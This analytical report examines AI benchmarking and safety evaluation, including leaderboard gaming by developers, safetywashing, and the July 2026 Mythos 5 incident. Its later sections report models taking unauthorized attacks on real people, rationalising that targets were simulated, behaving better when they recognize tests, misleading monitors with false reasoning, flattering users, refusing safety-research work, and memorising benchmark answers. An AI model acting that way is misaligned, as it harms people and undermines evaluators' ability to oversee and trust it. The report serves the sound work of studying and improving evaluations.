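On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It dropped to fifth when the site adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. The site then published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, in which Llama 4 consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked 32nd.

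The site's operators said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. They also promised to update their rules, which, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, had not specifically forbidden customized versions. Meta had also put the word "experimental" in the model's name. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview quoted by Branford and Kraft that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. That could be true even if Meta did not train on test questions.

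Maverick's fall from second to 32nd shows how much a developer can gain by tuning a model to voters' tastes, but it doesn't show that the released model was the 32nd best. Scores on the leaderboard were often very close. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* reports that the model ranked 15th of 101 at its release on an index that combines results from many benchmarks.

Meta tuned one version of its model for the leaderboard and gave developers another. This looks more like advertising than like a lab mistaking the leaderboard for its goal, since a company that based its decisions entirely on the leaderboard would presumably have released the version that scored best. That makes the case weaker evidence of a competency trap, although tuning the special version still took effort that Meta could have used elsewhere.

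### Testing many versions in private

Three weeks after the Llama 4 release, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that such customization was part of a wider practice. The paper analysed about two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 developers and found that Meta had tested 27 anonymous versions on the main leaderboard before the release, and 16 on a leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had tested 10 versions on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and academic labs had tested none. A developer could release its best version and leave the other scores unpublished. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the outcome, as do the site's operators.

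The researchers simulated a developer testing several versions, with scores that varied randomly around 1200, and recorded the highest score. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one result, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. The best of 10 random draws is typically 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 is 1.9 above it, so the two results imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and the simulated gain does depend almost entirely on that choice. Arena estimates that testing 50 versions raises a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

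The researchers also tried the strategy on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a developer can still benefit from noise by publishing only the higher score. If the margins are 95% intervals, this adds about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, and their margins of error also overlapped.

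Real differences between versions matter more for the competency trap than this kind of luck. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a developer often finishes with several candidates that are each better at different tasks, and may choose which to release based on a clear lead on the leaderboard. New votes would not remove that lead, because voters do prefer the chosen version. Arena considers this a useful service that helps developers find their best models. But if voters like long, cheerful answers, developers will tend to release models that give them, and may drop a version that is better at work voters rarely ask for.

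In March's race for first place, a lab with nine equally good rivals would win 10% of the time if each lab made one attempt. If that lab made 27 independent attempts and its rivals still made one each, it would win 75% of the time without having to explore a new method. The real advantage of private testing would be smaller, because versions of one model resemble each other and so aren't independent attempts.

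### Access to voters' questions

The leaderboard also gives developers data on what voters ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Arena responded that open models accounted for 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the researchers. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models alone. Adding the 29.7% for the other downloadable models brings the total to 38.6%, spread over 124 models, which is close to Arena's figure.

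Several policies produced the imbalance. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of comparisons, whereas the highest rate for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Developers that host their own models see every question those models receive, while developers whose models another company hosts could request only 20%. Testing more versions of a model also brings in more questions. When the researchers went from testing one version to testing three, the share of questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

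Past questions are useful because visitors repeat them. In the researchers' sample, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that a test should count as leaked as soon as anyone sends it to a model. They prefer timed competitions with new tasks. Most of them work at Kaggle, which hosts such competitions as a business.

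"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much the data could help by training three copies of a small Cohere model on the same number of examples, varying only how many came from the site. GPT-4o then compared the copies' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the site. The copies also took MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

| Training examples from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
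|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while MMLU accuracy fell slightly. The researchers concluded that the improvement was specific to the leaderboard. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that practice on voters' questions makes a model better at answering similar questions without improving its exam results. MMLU is too unlike conversation to measure whether the model also became more helpful to people who don't use the site. A second conversation test, with questions from a different group of users, would have been more informative.

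Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and no human votes, so a 112% gain there doesn't imply the same gain on the leaderboard. The researchers had noted that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but a correlation measured across ordinary models might not hold for models trained specifically on this kind of question. The experiment is good evidence that the data is valuable, but weaker evidence of how far it would raise a model's rank on the leaderboard.

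### How the site changed its rules

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. It also promised some changes. The table compares the researchers' five recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026.

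| Recommendation | Rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Arena gives developers the scores of unreleased models privately, and developers may withdraw a model during testing |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers may test several versions, with no fixed limit |
| Retire the same share of open and closed models | No such rule |
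| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain, whoever made them | Models usually have equal chances, but new and leading models may appear more often |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort the ranking because visitors' questions change over time. A model retired when most questions were in English keeps a score based on those questions, even if it would have done well on the later ones in Russian and Chinese.

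Arena now also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version, which removes most of the advantage from luck. A developer that wants a score before public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, a rule that would have prevented what Meta did.

The rules still let developers choose among many versions based on how much voters like them. Willison had criticized the site's first response for ignoring this. He argued that hiding the rejected versions' scores encourages companies to game the system and conceals how reliably they build good models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently newer edition of the rules, still lets developers test multiple versions privately. It also says Arena shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help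 them improve.

### Whether shared tests measure what they claim

Fair rules would not help if a test measured the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Height is easy to define and check, but "reasoning" can mean several things, so a test's designers have to choose one meaning and show that their questions measure it. For example, a software company might want to know whether a model gets sums right, while a psychologist might want to know whether it solves them as people do.

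Many designers skip these steps. Bean and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Branford and Kraft, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a disputed definition of what they were measuring or gave no definition. Slightly less than half offered no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* also points to weak construct validity and a lack of common standards. These figures count benchmarks that lack published support, and some of those may still be good.

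Baack and colleagues found similar problems in the five most popular tests of general knowledge, at least one of which appeared in 74.5% of the announcements. The tests' designers distinguish between knowledge and reasoning without defining the difference. The designers of GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam tried to write questions that nobody could answer with a web search, but recalling a hard-to-find fact may not require much reasoning. GPQA Diamond covers only chemistry, physics and biology, and its designers wrote it to help researchers study how people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Developers still use it to advertise general ability.

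Known errors don't seem to make a test less popular. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the 2025 announcements that mentioned the test came after that report. Developers may have judged the remaining questions good enough to compare models, or they may have kept the test because rivals were reporting it.

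Poor construct validity differs from a competency trap, but it can hide one. In the earlier example, method B overtakes method A after four trials, so a team that keeps testing will notice. But if the test doesn't measure what B is better at, B's score may never overtake A's, and even a patient team will give up on B.

### Who sets the tests

The companies that build AI models increasingly write the benchmarks as well. Across all 231 benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% at universities, compared with 49.3% and 33.0% for benchmarks published in 2025. Developers fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and 19 of those were new in 2025. OpenAI alone highlighted 10 that it had made.

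Branford and Kraft use the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice to argue that this gives a few companies power over the whole field. Whoever defines a popular test decides which work counts as progress. Other researchers then have to improve their scores on it to win attention and funding. Large companies profit most from these researchers' discoveries because the companies have the computers and customers to use them. Researchers who work on less common languages, or who study harm through interviews and observation, get less recognition because popular benchmarks don't measure what they do.

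One of their examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems created by Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for it, and the two organizations kept this secret until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and used the benchmark as evidence of the model's ability. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. The arrangement was a clear conflict of interest, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its promise.

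Although anyone can publish a benchmark, Branford and Kraft argue that few become standards, and that researchers who ignore those few risk having their work dismissed. They also reject the defence that advanced research is simply expensive, because they think the benchmarks themselves encourage a narrow and costly idea of progress.

The survey of announcements gives this argument mixed support. Three of the 15 most popular benchmarks (SimpleQA, MMMLU and SWE-bench Verified) came wholly or partly from OpenAI, so one lab's tests can become widely used. This resembles the trap of power that Levinthal and March described. But most benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements, which suggests that even large companies usually can't make rivals adopt a test. Branford and Kraft rely mainly on theory and individual cases, and don't measure whether labs do better on tests they wrote themselves.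 Companies may also have good reasons to write tests, since they can pay experts and often know where their models fail.

### Advertised scores and internal decisions

All of this evidence concerns the results that labs choose to publish. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the more technical documents in which developers usually report on safety. Labs could advertise different benchmarks while using similar private ones to guide development, which would make the monoculture stronger than it looks. It could also be weaker, because labs that advertise the same maths exam could be making decisions in quite different ways. Some labs, including OpenAI, have described a few of their internal measures, but not enough for a comparison across the industry.

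Private leaderboard tests take place before a release, so they bring outsiders closer to those decisions. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 such tests and more than 400 public models. Developers evidently value the results, but they might use them to choose a model, collect users' questions or prepare an advertisement. Finding out would require the developers' records of the versions they rejected, including how those versions did on other work.

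## Evidence on what safety work gets attention

Baack and colleagues found no safety benchmarks in the 2025 release announcements, but this is only weak evidence of neglect because they excluded model cards from their analysis. The safety work itself is better evidence, since researchers can count how much of it labs publish, see which subjects it covers and check what its tests measure.

Critics complain that chasing capability scores draws people and computing power away from safety, and that safety researchers concentrate on whatever they can easily score. These complaints need separate evidence, because a lab could spend far more on safety and still neglect important risks if all the money went into the same few tests.

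### Safety's share of published research

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading US universities. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "evaluation", then used an OpenAI language model to pick out the papers that were really about safety or reliability, which left 1,178. They divided credit for papers written across several institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

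By this count, safety and reliability made up 17% of the companies' papers (255 of 1,527) and 12% of the universities' (438 of 3,578). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities did.

These figures don't fit the complaint that capability scores crowd out safety. Companies are probably under the most pressure to raise scores, so one would expect them to publish relatively less on safety than universities, but they publish relatively more. However, the definition of safety is broad enough to include "performance benchmarking", so a paper introducing a harder coding test might count as safety research. Universities also compete on benchmarks, so they are an imperfect comparison.

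Publication counts miss much of the safety work that labs do. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, so a company's pre-release safety tests don't count unless it also publishes a paper about them. Paper counts are also a poor guide to how many people or how much computing power a lab devotes to safety. Google DeepMind produced 63% of the company papers, so the company averages mostly reflect its work. A single missing paper can also distort citation totals. The data lacked one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, while the OpenAI papers it included had 17,709 in total.

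Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that AI labs published less research in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest decline at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. A lab that publishes fewer safety papers may be doing less safety research or keeping more of it private. Private research can still make the lab's own models safer, but other labs can't learn from it.

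It is unclear whether labs report capability tests more completely than safety tests, because this count and the survey of announcements left out the documents with most of the safety results. Researchers could test for crowding out more directly by tracking a lab's safety staff and computing budget over several years and checking whether they shrink when a rival overtakes the lab on a leaderboard.

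### Subjects that companies study less

The companies' safety research increasingly dealt with alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) and testing models before release. Most research on ethics and bias came from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on high-risk uses and effects of AI, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. These made up only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'.

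The table shows how many papers each group published on each subject per 1,000 of its generative AI papers, calculated from the published counts.

| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy (such as hallucinations and coding errors) | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Behaviour (such as persuasion, flattery and addiction) | 4.5 | 3.9 |
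| Advertising and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Companies published relatively little on medicine, misinformation and finance, but twice as much as universities on accuracy. Accuracy is fairly easy to score, so this difference fits the complaint that developers favor work that is easy to score. But accuracy also matters to paying customers, which would be a simpler explanation.

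Universities don't sell chatbots, but like the companies, they published very little on how chatbots persuade or flatter people. Neither group published anything on addiction or on users who form relationships with chatbots. One reason may be that companies have records of millions of conversations, while outside researchers mostly have to rely on press reports and a few released collections of chats.

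The counts are small and depend on keywords. Companies published the equivalent of only six papers on behaviour in more than five years. The word "financial" alone could put a paper in the finance group, and only 18% of that group counted as safety research. Across all eight subjects, roughly two-fifths of papers did. The 4% therefore includes many papers that only apply AI to medicine or finance, and the true share of safety research on these subjects is probably lower.

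This is some evidence that safety research is narrow, but not that ease of scoring made it narrow. Alignment research includes work on deception and power-seeking, which are hard to score. Strauss and colleagues mostly blame commercial incentives and a belief that the greatest danger will come from the model itself, not from how people use it. Their one point about scoring is that researchers have to label every item in a test beforehand, so a test can cover only the problems they already know how to measure.

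### How safety benchmarks relate to capability

The number of safety benchmarks has grown quickly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites a survey by Röttger and colleagues in which about 46% of the relevant safety benchmarks dated from 2023, and another 15 appeared in the first two months of 2024. But critics whose work the paper reviews think that evaluation in general focuses too much on text and one-time tests, and too little on how models interact with people and other software over time. If most new safety benchmarks have the same format, they may add little to the range of risks covered.

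A safety benchmark can also turn out to measure something else. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether models do better on safety tests simply because they are more capable:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and served as each model's capability score.
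3. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the second and third swap places, then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly opposite rankings give −1.

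For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. The table shows the results for safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
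| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as a language model judges it | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Expert science questions (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors' votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not assuming a stereotype when facts are missing | −0.37 |
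| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

A lab could improve its results on the first six benchmarks just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such a gain as progress on safety "safetywashing". Their example is the other half of BBQ, whose questions supply the missing facts and so have clear answers. BBQ's designers included these questions only for comparison, and scores on them correlated at 0.77 with capability. Google DeepMind still reported those scores as a measure of safety.

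A model that scores better on these benchmarks can still be safer. If it repeats fewer medical myths, it will probably harm fewer patients, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that ordinary progress won't solve. Sycophancy is a clear example, because the more capable models in their sample were more sycophantic, so a lab that worked only on capability might have made the problem worse.

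The correlations come from 26 models, so a measured value of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, and the bias tests may be more closely linked to capability than they appear. Ren and colleagues also describe the results for sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI as low correlations, but a correlation of −0.67 is as strong as one of 0.67, in the opposite direction. A benchmark that tracks capability across many models can still be useful for comparing two ways of training the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its results. The score mostly reflects accuracy when researchers compare different models, but it may isolate the quality of the confidence estimates when they compare methods on one model.

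In this study, more capable models knew more about ethics but did not behave more ethically. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without measuring each new test, but evidence from 2026 supports it. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that OpenAI's new model took unauthorized actions in simulated cybersecurity exercises more often than two of its predecessors.

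### Whether safety needs different criteria

Lotfi and colleagues think the problem goes deeper than badly designed tests. AI researchers used to ask mainly whether machines could behave intelligently. They could avoid arguing about what intelligence is, because many tasks had answers that didn't depend on who was judging. A photograph either contains a bird or doesn't, and the rules of Go are fixed. Researchers now also ask whether machines can be intelligent while remaining safe, aligned and understandable. Lotfi and colleagues argue that researchers can't simply discover the answers to this question, because people must first decide what those words should mean.

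In 2017, Chouldechova proved that some reasonable definitions of fairness conflict. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. There are two groups of 1,000 applicants. In group A, 500 would default, and in group B, 200 would. In both groups, the model catches 80% of the people who would default, and 80% of the people it flags would default. But it wrongly flags 20% of the people in group A who would repay, compared with 5% in group B.

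In group A, the model flags 500 people, including 100 who would have repaid. That is 20% of the group's 500 reliable applicants. In group B, it flags 200 people, including 40 of the 800 reliable applicants, or 5%. A reliable applicant is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A. In general,

share of reliable applicants flagged = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × c

where p is the share of the group that would default, v is the share of flags that are correct, and c is the share of defaulters the model catches. If p differs between groups, then v, c and the share of reliable applicants flagged can't all be equal unless the model is perfect. A benchmark can measure all three exactly, but somebody has to decide which ones ought to be equal.

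Lotfi and colleagues object to choosing research by safety scores before anyone has checked that the scores track what people care about, though they don't object to measuring safety. For capability, decades of experience showed that better benchmark scores usually meant better systems. They argue that without similar experience for safety, a field that optimizes its scores will progress toward whichever definition of safety became popular first. They also worry that governments are writing benchmarks into regulation, which would make a poor definition much harder to change. The EU's AI Act, for example, gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

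On this argument, benchmarking could be a competency trap for AI researchers. They became very good at using scores to improve capability, and may use the same method for safety work even if slower methods would suit it better.

The contrast between capability and safety is less sharp than Lotfi and colleagues suggest. Some capabilities, such as writing well, also lack an agreed standard, and some safety questions have fairly clear answers. Few people would dispute that a model should not attack a stranger's software during a test. The practical difficulty is finding out whether it would. UK AISI describes testing whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance as a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what it can do.

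### What a failed safety test revealed

An accident in July 2026 let researchers compare what a model knew about safety with what it did. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions against real people during a cybersecurity test. The actions did no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), such conduct occurred in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards Anthropic uses for general release, so that rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

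In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the most serious episode in a simulation. They returned the model to a point just before the harmful action, changed the information it had, and either let it continue with its task or asked it directly about the situation. As they added evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the test, the model more often answered correctly that the action would cause harm. But when it continued with the task, it still took the action in every run they observed.

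Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often behaved this way. A test that only asked questions would have made all six look safe, because each consistently recognized the harm when asked. Such a test measures whether a model knows what is harmful, so it is closer to ETHICS, which Ren and colleagues studied, than to a test of behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they did not test this explanation. The size of the gap between what the models recognized and what they did also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

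### Measured improvement and models that recognize tests

The strongest reply to Lotfi and colleagues is that nobody can fix a problem like this without measuring it. They themselves mention the argument that training on human feedback succeeded because researchers could evaluate the results. Ren and colleagues also cite techniques that made models markedly more robust without necessarily making them more capable.

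In the simulation, Mythos 5 attacked in every run without an explicit instruction not to, but in only 3 of 25 runs when the researchers added one. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, did not attack at all. Without such a test, Anthropic would find it much harder to tell whether a new model was less likely to attack than the old one.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement in Opus 5.5 is real. Järviniemi and colleagues think part of it may come from the model noticing more often that someone might be testing its alignment, and noticing this generally led models not to attack. In 100 other simulated scenarios, they again found that more recent Anthropic models were more aware of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better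 training or greater awareness of being tested.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, but otherwise misbehaves 40% of the time. If it recognizes 10% of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in 36% of them. If a later version recognizes 90% of tests, they will see it misbehave in only 4%, even though it behaves no better in real use. A lab that chose its training methods by this score could unintentionally select the method that made models best at recognizing tests.

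A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual, but one that thinks nothing around it is real may behave worse. Mythos 5 often concluded, on poor evidence, that the real person was part of a simulation, and used this to justify continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of their study because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

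One recommendation is that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation, partly because some models also say this in real use. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to do the work. A model that refuses a task can't sabotage it, so the lack of sabotage is weak evidence of what it would do if it accepted.

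Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare failures. A model that misbehaves in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 test runs without misbehaving. If companies use the model for a million similar tasks, they can expect about 30,000 failures. This is less of a problem for capability tests, since a model that fails 3% of the time is usually still useful, but may be unusable if those failures cause serious harm.

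Reading a model's reasoning can supplement the score, but only 11% to 57% of the runs that contained an attack, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that false justifications in the reasoning can mislead the automatic monitors that check a model's work by making an action look acceptable.

Labs use other evidence besides test scores. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour. AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic. These efforts count against the idea that safety researchers can't see beyond their existing tests, but they don't show how much weight labs give the other evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

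### Competency trap or commercial incentives

Safety research is in a competency trap only if a better method looks worse because people lack practice with it, and current feedback does not show its potential. The best candidate is studying how models behave during long tasks and in real use. The July incident revealed behavior that question-based tests would have missed, and OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem with the 2025 GPT-4o update that the company's evaluations had not caught. But these cases show only that the slower methods find different problems. Strauss and colleagues argue for more research on real use, but they do not show that it would prevent more harm than the same effort spent on alignment.

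Lack of practice may explain some of the weaknesses in tests for misalignment. AISI calls these tests "nascent", so some of the weaknesses may disappear as researchers gain experience. Lack of access may be a bigger obstacle for studies of real use. The companies have the data and may already have plenty of private practice, but university researchers can't get that practice without the data.

The condition about feedback fits safety research least well. In the worked example, the team could compare methods A and B on a single scale, but safety researchers usually have no common scale for comparing a benchmark with six months of observation. The slower method is therefore not shown to be worse, but it also never gets a result that could show it is better. Benchmark results still come sooner and are easier to see, which are the advantages March saw in exploitation.

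Commercial incentives explain much of the pattern without a competency trap. A company that publishes evidence that its chatbot makes people dependent may help the people who are suing it, whereas reducing coding errors gives it a better product to sell. Managers could know that research on dependence is valuable and still decide not to fund or publish it. These incentives are a weaker explanation for the universities, which published almost as little on behaviour.

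Giving independent researchers access to records of real use, as Strauss and colleagues recommend, would help distinguish these explanations. If secrecy and fear of lawsuits are the main obstacles, useful studies should follow soon after the records become available. If a competency trap is the main obstacle, the early studies would be clumsy and hard to compare with benchmark results, and reviewers and funders would lose interest before researchers had learned to do them well.

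## Cases of labs following, dropping or overriding a metric

Outsiders rarely see a lab weigh a score against other evidence, and most of what they know comes from the labs' own accounts. These accounts can show that a company released a model because it scored well, even though some testers had doubts, but they can't show how often this happens, because labs choose which decisions to describe. OpenAI could hardly avoid explaining an update that it had withdrawn from hundreds of millions of users. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, had good reason to publicize a choice that made it look responsible. But a lab would probably tell nobody about the kind of decision that creates a competency trap, such as dropping a promising method after a week because of a poor score.

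### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in the model's first year. Engineers often tested many small changes separately, then combined them and evaluated the result. Among other changes, the April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' ratings, so that training favoured the kinds of answer people had marked with a thumbs-up.

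The evaluations looked good, including most of those that tested behaviour, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers were uneasy about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had specifically asked the testers to look for it. OpenAI says it considered holding back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but went ahead because of the users' response. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automatic evals and user tests over the testers.

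The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

OpenAI first blamed GPT‑4o's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A user may give a thumbs-up when the model calls a bad plan brilliant, then regret it a month later. In a longer post, OpenAI added that each change to the model had looked beneficial alone, but together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

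Small effects can add up without anyone noticing. Suppose each of five changes makes an extra 2% of answers flattering, and a test can detect only differences of 3 percentage points or more. Each change would pass, but the combined model would flatter users in an extra 10% of answers. A test of the combined model could have caught such a buildup, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let problems of personality, reliability or deception stop a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user tests looked good. The posts came too soon afterwards to show whether the company kept these commitments.

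The case meets only some of the conditions for a competency trap. A better guide existed, since the testers had noticed something that the metrics did not show. The ratings also made the update look better than it was, because they recorded only how users felt at the time. But the testers were experienced model designers who spent a lot of time with each new model, so lack of practice was not why OpenAI overruled them. It overruled them because they had only an impression to set against favourable data.

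Overruling testers may have been a sensible habit. Suppose only one in four of the updates they doubt has a serious problem. A manager who ignores them will be right three times out of four, and will probably become more confident each time. Ignoring them is still a mistake if a bad launch does more than four times as much harm as a delay. OpenAI's posts include no figures on earlier warnings, so it is unclear whether the company had learned from past successes to discount its testers' doubts.

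### The end of SWE-bench Verified at OpenAI

OpenAI had helped create the coding test it later abandoned. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, with three people checking each task, and kept 500. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company wanted the test partly for its Preparedness Framework, its system for tracking dangerous capabilities. The ability to do software work unaided was a key part of the framework's medium risk level for autonomy, so the scores that developers used to advertise their models were also evidence about safety.

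On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and it urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test.

It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

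- In 35.5%, the checks were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task failed any program that lacked a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions.
- In 18.8%, the checks were too wide and covered work that the instructions left out. One task described a single bug but tested for fixes to three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

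These percentages imply about 82 flawed tasks. A model that solved every other task would score about 84%, so by February the best models were already close to the highest score they could legitimately get. Yet *Beyond Passing Tests* reports a best score of 97% by September. If that result covered all 500 tasks with the original checks, the model must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. It might have guessed some of the hidden requirements, but it might also have remembered them.

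OpenAI had already seen signs of memorization in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one task, the model mentioned a setting that was not in the instructions and correctly identified the software version that introduced it. The best score had risen by 30 tasks in six months, so leaked knowledge could have been as important as real progress, although older models may also have solved some of the 31.

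In a safety assessment, checks that reject correct code make a model look less capable, and so less risky, than it is, while leaked solutions make it look more capable. These errors could cancel out in the average score, but they can't be relied on to do so.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a test of the same kind in which it had found fewer and milder leaks. It also promised to invest in private tests such as GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers judge the whole result. GDPval differs more from the earlier benchmark, and OpenAI acknowledges that it takes far more resources.

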